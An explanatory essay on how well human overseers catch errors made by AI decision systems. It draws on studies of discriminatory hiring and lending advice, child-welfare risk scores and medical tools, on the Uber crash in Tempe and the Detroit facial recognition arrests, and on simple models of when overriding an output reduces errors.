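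The first experiment also gives little support for choosing sceptical overseers. Participants' general attitudes to AI and their views of this system's reliability had no measurable effect on how they treated patients or judged the drug. Doctors also showed the same pattern that the researchers had found among members of the public in an earlier study.

### Overriding without correcting

Overseers can also reject a lot of a system's advice and still leave its errors in place. In the European Commission Joint Research Centre study *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) examined whether people correct discriminatory recommendations or add bias of their own.

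The researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict who would do well. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to hire or lend to one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

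About a third of the professionals decided without an AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. Participants knew which AI they had. The researchers also warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, according to the conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

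The warning seems to have made little difference. Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, and they followed the discriminatory "generic" AI as readily as the fair one. Without an AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, while the generic AI shifted choices towards men and towards Germans over Italians. The generic AI's effect on women is less clear. The conference paper reports discrimination against women overall. The detailed analysis in the full report finds less gender discrimination overall with either AI, but a bias against women among male participants who used the generic one.

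The participants ignored much of the AI's advice but still absorbed its bias, because their overrides did not specifically target the discriminatory recommendations. When someone rejects good and bad advice alike, the advice they do follow still pushes their decisions in the AI's direction. The participants' own preferences also affected their choices about as much as they did without an AI, so the result could contain both human and machine biases. A benefits office could therefore be wrong to cite a high override rate as proof of careful oversight, just as it would be wrong to cite a reviewer's signature.

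The professionals would also have earned more by following the AI's recommendations. Bankers with the generic AI got back about 110 points on each 100-point loan, compared with 109 for bankers who decided alone and 120 if every recommendation had been followed. By the two tests from the heart-sound study, bankers with the AI did no worse than unaided humans but much worse than the AI. These figures may overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers did not evaluate their models on a separate set of applicants.

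In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals gave some idea of why they struggled. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their own or the AI's decisions were right, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

Doctors also reject good advice from AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* is a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Sánchez also describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Models have improved greatly since then, so a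 doctor working with an AI would probably find it harder now to beat the AI alone on a task like this.

### Where overseers caught errors

The best-known evidence that overseers can correct a faulty system comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault then made it calculate some scores from wrong data, often by treating information in a family's records as zero.

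*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. It would have been unethical to show staff wrong scores deliberately as an experiment. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent an investigator to almost 60% of those where the tool had underestimated the risk, but only about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings suggest that staff had judged well. Among the investigated cases, more than half of those with underestimated risk led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

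Staff were worse at recognising scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The tool labelled some cases there as "mandatory" investigations, which staff could turn down only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those given it by mistake.

The difference is real but modest, and most of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. This appears no better than the result for the heart-sound participants, who accepted wrong advice about 42% of the time in the last block, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a family with a mistaken label might still need a visit for other reasons.

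A more important limit is that the "correct" score in this study is what the model would have calculated without the fault, which may still be wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore show that staff compensated for bad data, but not that they would notice a flaw in the model itself. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites some evidence that they can. In other research on the Allegheny tool, the tool's own decisions were racially biased, and staff reduced the bias by overriding them.

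A randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county produced better results. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children whose cases came before teams of about five social workers. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group.

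The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate. They did not do it by investigating more families or by sending investigators wherever the score was high. When they had the tool, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. The teams' notes suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history, left them freer to concentrate on the current allegation and on changes at home.

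This was a clear success compared with unaided teams. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they relied on simulation for this because legal and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide. The trial shows that people and an algorithm can work well together, but it doesn't measure how often people would catch the algorithm's errors, because nobody deliberately included wrong scores.

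### Why the results differ

The child-welfare results are better than the average for this field. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same research. Outperforming both is a demanding standard, known as synergy. The average also covers very different tasks, so it can't predict how a particular office will do.

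The most plausible explanation for the difference is that the child-welfare staff had information besides the score. In Allegheny, they heard the call and could check the county's records, which still held the correct data when the tool had miscalculated. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the score covered family history, and the teams also knew what the caller had just reported. The professionals in the hiring and lending study saw only the characteristics the AI was given. In the benefits office, the payslip would provide the extra information they lacked.

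But independent information isn't enough. The radiologists had the whole mammogram in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also mattered that the Allegheny staff had time to inspect the data and had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived, so they knew how to reach a conclusion without a score.

The amount of work it takes to check the output may also matter. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps in such tasks because it points to a particular spot the radiologist can examine, whereas checking a complete diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. This would fit Allegheny too, because someone with the family's records open could easily see that a score based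 on missing history was too low.

Feedback might help people learn when to trust a system. The reanalysis found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better joint performance when participants also got feedback, and with worse performance when they did not. But the doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* got feedback on every patient and still did not learn that the labels were worthless. They saw only the outcome of the choice they had made and had to work out what would have happened otherwise. Showing them the recovery rates for treated and untreated patients side by side might have been more effective.

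Some errors are almost impossible to see from a single case, even for a good overseer. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that an independent evaluation of more than 38,000 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who saw one alert at a time had no good way to discover this. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such failures because they can track a system's results across many patients.

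Hardly any of these studies varied one condition while holding the others constant, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributes. The evidence seems strongest for independent information, because both child-welfare studies credit it and the experiments with poor results mostly withheld it.

### Losing the skill to check

Even an overseer who can catch errors today may lose that ability. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But the machinery usually fails when something unusual happens, which is when the job requires the most skill. An operator who has spent months watching the system has had little practice running the plant by hand, and gets even less as the automation becomes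 more reliable.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first automated plants benefited from operators who had learned to do the work manually, and that later generations would lack that experience. The Allegheny staff were in a similar position to those first operators. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join the hotline after the tool was introduced will be as good at noticing its errors.

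The most direct evidence of skill loss in medicine comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Nineteen experienced doctors at four centres began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies that these doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

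This is an early warning, not proof. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in the patients or some other trend could explain part of the decline. The true decline could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts, and the doctors may have become less attentive without losing skill. Sánchez's search found no other direct study of the question.

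Patients may still be better off overall. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, a similar AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Problems arise when the AI is unavailable or misses a growth that the doctor would once have seen. A hospital that measured its doctors' performance only with the AI switched on would not discover this. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that asking doctors for their own assessment first might help preserve their skills, though it did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. It would also lengthen each diagnosis.

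## Who is responsible for oversight, and do they have the power to act?

Skilled staff can catch an AI system's errors only if it is their job and they have the means to do it. Organisations get this wrong when they assign oversight to nobody, to several people who each assume that another is checking, or to someone who lacks the knowledge or authority to act.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" leaves open who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect. It compares the use of such labels to greenwashing, in which companies make a product sound better for the environment than it is. Because the argument is about language, it doesn't show how often systems with these labels lack effective oversight.

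When an organisation leaves a gap in responsibility, it has probably named someone for individual decisions but no one for the system as a whole. Organisations rarely name no one at all. The benefits office has an officer for every file, but it may have no one assigned to count how many flags were wrong. A policy that "staff will review" the flags isn't enough if no one on the staff knows it applies to them.

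Naming more people can make each of them feel less responsible. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on an imagined hiring system that scores recorded job interviews. They found this risk between two designated overseers. For example, the system makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor and the applicant's first language isn't English. A hiring manager who sees a low score might assume the technicians have tested for this, while the technicians see a good average and assume the manager listens to the recordings.

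A second overseer can make oversight worse. If one careful reviewer catches 80% of errors, two such reviewers working independently would miss only 4%. But if each is less careful because the other is there, and each catches only half the errors, together they would miss 25%, compared with 20% for one careful reviewer alone. This may be why the AI Act requires two people to verify a facial recognition match separately.

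Even a single, clearly named overseer may not know enough. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system that sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had full authority over the aircraft but had received little information or training about the system, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. This contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

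### Advisers without authority: the 2020 exam grades

The opposite problem, expertise without authority, arose in the United Kingdom in 2020, when the pandemic had forced schools to cancel exams. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades for GCSEs and A-levels, the main school qualifications at 16 and 18. The algorithm relied on each school's past results, so a strong student at a school with a weak record could lose a university place. According to the EDPS, it gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and it affected disadvantaged students most.

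Ofqual set up an External Advisory Group but gave it no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society also offered to help review the algorithm, and Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. An adviser who can't change a system and has signed such an agreement may also be unable to warn the public about it, which can leave them with very little influence.

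Baum and Laux tested for a human in the loop by asking what happens if the person does nothing. A similar test can show whether an adviser has authority, by asking what happens if the adviser objects. At Ofqual, the algorithm could still run if an adviser objected.

The EDPS does not report what the advisers recommended, so it's unclear whether a more powerful group would have stopped the algorithm. But officials had the power to change the system all along, and used it only after students had received their A-level results. Within days, after protests by students, they replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' assessments.

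### What each layer of oversight can see

Authority is also of little use to someone who can't see the fault. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers, whose members see different things:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. The overseer corrects or blocks a wrong one before it does harm.
- **Systemic oversight** follows many cases over time. Developers, senior staff or safety teams look for patterns, and then retrain the system or change how people use it.
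- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual obligations. Compliance officers and regulators can demand changes or withdraw a system's approval.

In one worked example, a tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans finds 95 of every 100 bleeds when a hospital group installs it. The group then changes its scanner settings, and over the next year the figure falls to 85. Each of ten radiologists sees about 20 patients with bleeds a month, so the number the tool misses rises from about one a month per radiologist to about three.

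A radiologist who examines the scan can protect that patient by spotting a missed bleed and correcting the report, but would struggle to tell that the tool has got worse. Even at its original accuracy, the tool would by chance miss three or more of a radiologist's 20 bleeds in about one month out of thirteen. And since the decline is slow, no month looks much worse than the one before.

A safety officer who sees the figures for all ten radiologists could be nearly certain that something had changed, even when none of the radiologists could be. The tool's combined misses rise from about 10 a month to about 30, out of 200 bleeds, and chance would almost never produce a jump that large.

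This only works if the records are right. When the tool misses a bleed and a radiologist who trusts it misses it too, no correction is logged, and the tool appears to have been correct. If radiologists come to rely on it more, its recorded accuracy could hold steady while its real accuracy falls. The hospital therefore needs an independent check, such as patients' later scans. Gaube and colleagues also suggest watching for changes in the number of alerts. A tool that misses more bleeds may raise fewer of them, though a busy department might welcome the drop without investigating it.

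Averages can also hide a serious fault that affects only some cases. Suppose the tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 65% on one scanner that handles a tenth of the bleeds, but stays at 95% elsewhere. Overall accuracy falls only to 92%. Someone has to break the results down by scanner and by patient group to find such faults.

| Fault in the tool | Radiologist | Hospital safety team or developer | Auditor or regulator |
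|---|---|---|---|
| It marks a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed on one scan | Yes, by examining the image | Only as one entry in a log | Rarely |
| Its accuracy slips from 95% to 85% over a year | Unlikely | Yes, if the records contain the correct diagnoses | Yes, if an audit covers those records |
| It fails on one scanner or patient group | Perhaps a suspicion | Yes, with separate figures for each | Yes, with separate figures for each |
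| An update makes it slightly worse in every hospital | Unlikely | The developer, if hospitals share their data | Yes, if enough hospitals report incidents |
| Staff use it on patients outside its approved purpose | Yes, if they know the limits | Yes, if the logs describe the patients | Yes, by comparing its use with the approval |

The power to act is divided as well. In the example by Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist can override the tool on a particular scan. A clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor, and a regulator can require retraining. The developer can repair the tool but doesn't see the patients, so repairs depend on information from the radiologist, who sees the first odd cases but can't fix the tool. People at each level rely on those at the others to pass on what they know.

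When roles are unclear, the fault most likely to go unnoticed is a gradual decline in the system's performance. The hospital may assume that the vendor is watching for it, while the vendor assumes that the hospital is, because the hospital has the patients' results. The AI Act requires deployers to monitor their high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify which employee should check the figures each month.

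Gaube and colleagues describe how a hospital could arrange its oversight, but they did not measure whether this arrangement catches a failing tool. The best-documented case of oversight that was weak at every layer happened on a road in Arizona.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An automated driving system was controlling the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

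Uber required the operator to watch the road and the system, with hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take control in an emergency. The operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes, but it then gave both jobs to one person. Uber said that the tablet had made note-taking simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that the change also gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second observer from the car.

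The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such a situation, in case of a false alarm, and it did not alert the operator during that second. After the delay, it could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began planning a gentle slowdown. For most of the last few seconds, an attentive operator was the only effective protection.

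The Volvo came with collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its systems switched on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

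The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up 1 second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

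The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and failing to deal with automation complacency, which is inattention to a system that usually works. The other contributing factors were weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

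These findings concern all three layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. The operator was the real-time overseer. Uber's managers could have provided systemic oversight, because a camera in every car recorded the operator. But supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Uber also had no dedicated safety manager and had left those duties to the head of operations.

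Arizona should have provided compliance oversight, but it had no process for approving tests. Seventeen days before the crash, its governor issued an order requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement about safety and legal compliance. Uber never sent one because it kept an operator in the car, which exempted it from the requirement. The state did not check what the operator could do or was doing.

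Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they would not charge Uber. That November, the county attorney had still not decided whether to charge the operator, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

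### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an accident on a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

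Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another reading, which was misleading. Managers had also put off dealing with a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. Someone in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault, as these operators were, but Elish objects that the blame stopped with them.

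Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. A software fault made it report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone knows much about the causes.

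That matches the early reaction in Tempe. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief suspected that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the operator. But Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and their press coverage, which can show that this pattern exists but not how common it is. Elish also wrote before the NTSB published its full findings.

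### Does the Tempe operator fit?

The findings count against the idea that the operator had little control. She could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering. She had a clear view of the woman, and the investigators ruled out fatigue. Uber had trained operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and had forbidden them to use phones. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power, and she would have had epistemic access if she had looked up. Ofqual's advisers, by contrast, had no way to change the algorithm however closely they studied it.

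Complacency doesn't entirely excuse her either. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency, and noted that research has consistently shown people to be very poor at watching automation for failures. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. But complacency explains a wandering mind better than a decision to put on a television show, and the NTSB also described one of her long glances down as deliberate.

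Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would look away from the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. It checked the videos infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. In the same period it removed the second operator from its cars. It also ran the cars without Volvo's emergency braking, and the operator had no say in either decision.

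The concept fits the criminal case better than it fits the investigation. The NTSB attributed the crash to the operator, Uber, the pedestrian and the state, while the courts punished only the operator. This doesn't prove that she took blame that belonged to Uber, because prosecutors have to show that a particular person or company committed a crime, and poor safety management may not meet that test. Uber also faced some consequences, as it settled with the pedestrian's family and the governor suspended its testing in Arizona.

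It seems most reasonable to blame both the operator, for not watching the road, and Uber, for a set-up in which one person's inattention was enough for someone to die. Punishing the operator did nothing to fix that set-up, but Uber addressed it before resuming testing by putting a second person back in each car, installing cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away, keeping Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and rewriting its own software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the car with the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision without any help from the operator.

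## When should the overseer step in?

Uber required its test operators to take control in an emergency, and a pedestrian in the car's path was clearly an emergency. Most overseers have to judge less obvious cases, often under a rule that amounts to "intervene when necessary". That rule doesn't specify how strong the evidence of a mistake must be. In the benefits office, one officer might reject a flag on the slightest doubt, and another only after finding a payslip that disproves it. A manager could not show that either had broken the rule.

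Gaube and colleagues note that an organisation can decide in advance when the overseer should intervene, through policies and guidelines, or leave the decision to the overseer's expertise at the time. They recommend clear guidelines on whether and when to intervene, which professionals in the hiring and lending study also asked for. No list of conditions can cover every unusual case, so a written threshold works best as a minimum, where the overseer must override when the condition is met and may do so in other cases.

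### Overriding, pausing and withdrawing

To override one output, the officer needs evidence about that case, such as the seasonal worker's payslip. To pause the system, the council needs evidence about many cases, because any system makes occasional mistakes. Withdrawing the system for good requires a reason to think the office would do better without it than with a repaired version.

The threshold for pausing a system can be a number of errors. Suppose the software normally gets 5% of its flags wrong, and each month someone checks a random sample of 200 flags against the claimants' records. The council would expect about 10 mistakes, and could decide to pause the system in any month with 18 or more. If the error rate were still 5%, this would happen by chance about once in 80 months. If the rate had doubled to 10%, it would happen in about seven months in ten. A lower threshold would catch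 more real declines in accuracy but also cause more needless pauses.

A pause can cover only part of a system. In the hospital example by Gaube and colleagues, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups. The council could likewise stop using its software for people with irregular incomes until the company fixes it.

To decide whether to withdraw the software, the council has to compare the software and its overseers with the best alternative, such as officers choosing by hand which files to investigate. It might decide in advance to withdraw the software if a second repair fails.

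### When overriding reduces errors

The suspicious benefits officer who rejected 25 correct flags did more harm than good, and a simple inequality shows when this happens. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. Assume that each decision has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output fixes it and overriding a correct one creates an error. Review then removes *e* × *h* errors per output and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. If both kinds of error cost the same, review reduces errors only when

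*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

A system with a 5% error rate makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. An overseer who corrects 60% of them, close to the 58% that participants managed in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, would fix 30 and leave 20. But if the overseer also wrongly overrides 10% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 95 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 115.

Because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, this overseer does more harm than good, despite catching most errors and leaving 90% of the correct outputs alone. To break even, they would have to keep *f* down to *eh*/(1 − *e*), or about 3.2%. If the system's error rate were 1%, the limit would be about 0.6%. So an overseer who keeps working the same way as a system improves can go from helping to doing harm.

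In other words, more than half of the overrides must be right. In the example, only 30 of the 125 are. A council can check this by investigating a sample of its overrides, without knowing how many errors its officers missed. It can also make overrides more likely to be right by sending officers only the outputs most likely to be wrong, since *e* is higher among those.

The inequality doesn't account for the overseer's time. It also overstates the benefit of review when there are more than two possible answers, because an overseer may replace one wrong answer with another.

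### When one kind of error costs more

In the benefits office, the two errors are not equally bad. A wrong flag that goes uncorrected can cost someone their home, while a wrongly rejected flag might only let an overpayment continue until the next check. If an uncorrected error costs *k* times as much as a wrongful override, review is worthwhile when

*k* × *e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The overseer in the example fixes 30 errors and creates 95, so review is worthwhile once *k* exceeds about 3.2. Suppose *k* is 10, so that each system error does 10 units of harm and each wrongful override does 1. The 50 errors would do 500 units of harm without review. Review leaves 20 of them and adds 95 wrongful overrides, which together do 295 units of harm. It more than doubles the number of errors, from 50 to 115, but reduces the harm by 41%. At this value of *k*, the overseer could wrongly override almost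 32% of correct outputs before review stopped being worthwhile. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time, the same overseer would fix 6 errors and create 99, so *k* would have to exceed 16.5.

A wrongful override is sometimes worse than an uncorrected error. If a doctor dismisses a true warning of sepsis, the patient may die, whereas following a false warning may only lead to an unnecessary blood test. If a wrongful override does five times as much harm as an uncorrected error, the break-even *f* in the original example falls from 3.2% to about 0.6%.

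If accepting a wrong output is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the officer should override an output when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the officer should reject a flag only if it is more likely wrong than right. If *k* is 10, a chance of about 9% is enough. Officers in a busy office can't estimate such chances precisely, but they can follow either "reject it if you have a real doubt" or "reject it only if it is probably wrong", and these rules lead to very different decisions.

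Choosing *k* means deciding how much a wrongly stopped payment matters compared with an overpayment. Councillors or senior managers should make that choice, because otherwise each officer will make it privately. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a simpler way to account for the stakes when AI systems take actions. Low-risk actions can go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones need a person to confirm them with the evidence displayed, and high-risk ones need independent verification.

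### Ability and willingness to intervene

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse overseers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal, in this case an AI error, from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well overseers can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper about language models that review recommendations, points out that accuracy can change because a reviewer has become better at seeing the difference or because the reviewer has become more suspicious. A council that looks only at accuracy cannot tell which has happened.

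*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For the overseer who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 10% of correct outputs, *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. The best threshold depends on the error rate and the costs. In the notation used here, the overseer should override when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one:

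(1 − *e*) / (*k* × *e*)

With a 5% error rate and equal costs, that number is 19. Suppose the overseer adopts this threshold but gets no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Under the theory's usual assumptions, they would correct about 12% of the errors and wrongly override about 0.4% of the correct outputs. Errors would fall from 50 to about 47. The more cautious overseer would no longer do more harm than good, but the improvement would be so small that employing them would hardly be worthwhile.

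If *k* is 10, the number falls to 1.9. The best overseer with the same sensitivity would then correct about 64% of errors and wrongly override about 12% of correct outputs, which is close to what this overseer already does. The same pattern of overrides can therefore be nearly ideal in one office and harmful in another where *k* is different.

When missing an error is as bad as wrongly overriding a correct output, the overseer can substantially reduce total errors only by getting better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, because an instruction to be stricter or more lenient won't achieve this. If putting the payslip on the screen let the officer correct 90% of errors and wrongly override only 2% of correct outputs, total errors would fall from 50 to 24.

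Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, where the overseer first needs a standard of fairness. If the software flags seasonal workers twice as often as other claimants, an officer can't tell whether this is an error until the council has decided what counts as fair treatment.

An AI system can also change how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in the UK saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI, and others received recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Those with recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present, although their accuracy did not differ significantly. Another group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The amount of evidence they needed did not change significantly, but they took about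 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for people given only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task performed better, but the amount of evidence they needed shifted just as much.

Benk and Miller compare their word-puzzle task to a forensic analyst's decision about whether a suspect matches the evidence, where a lower threshold means more false accusations. Word puzzles differ greatly from police work, and participants stayed fairly cautious even when given recommendations. But detectives using facial recognition have accepted weak evidence, much as the comparison suggests.

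### The arrest of Robert Williams

In a typical facial recognition search, police submit a still image of a suspect, software looks for similar faces among mug shots or driving licence photos, and an examiner picks the most likely candidate. Because the software looks for resemblance, it can produce a plausible candidate even if the offender isn't in the database.

In 2018 a shoplifter took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the ACLU, which represented Robert Williams, police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired licence photo of Williams. Detroit police put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the store that day and had only watched the same video. The contractor picked Williams. A detective then applied for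 an arrest warrant and left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the match and the lineup were.

Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. He was not the man in the video. Several people could have stopped the arrest, including the examiner, the detective and the magistrate, but each step made the next look better supported than it was.

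The ACLU says Detroit had no policy on facial recognition when police ran the search. The city's police board approved one in 2019. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news site, the policy required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it. A match counted only as a lead, and police could not arrest someone based on a match alone. In February 2023, while this policy was in force, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match.

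The word "sole" weakened the rule, because once a witness picked the suspect from a lineup, the police could say that they were not relying on the match alone. But the software had selected that person for looking like the offender, so an honest witness was likely to choose the same face. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this "essentially" a rigged lineup. The ACLU of Maryland has urged that state's police not to count a lineup as the independent evidence that Maryland law requires after a match.

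According to EFF, a digital rights group, a former Detroit police chief estimated in 2020 that facial recognition technology would misidentify people 96% of the time. He hadn't measured this, but if his estimate was even roughly right, an officer who rejected every match would make far fewer errors than one who accepted every match. In that case, officers should start by assuming that a match is wrong and require strong evidence before acting on it.

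### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and agreeing to new rules. The rules replace a general warning with a condition for each step. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets them out in full.

| Step | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Run a search | A usable still image, and reasonable suspicion that the person had a role in a serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion | An examiner, who must reject requests that don't qualify |
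| Issue a match as a lead | A second examiner agrees | Both examiners and a supervisor sign |
| Hold a photo lineup | Independent, reliable evidence that the suspect committed the crime, and a witness who saw the offender in person | A supervisor |
| Arrest someone or request a warrant | Independent, reliable evidence besides the match and any lineup identification | Two commanding officers approve in writing |
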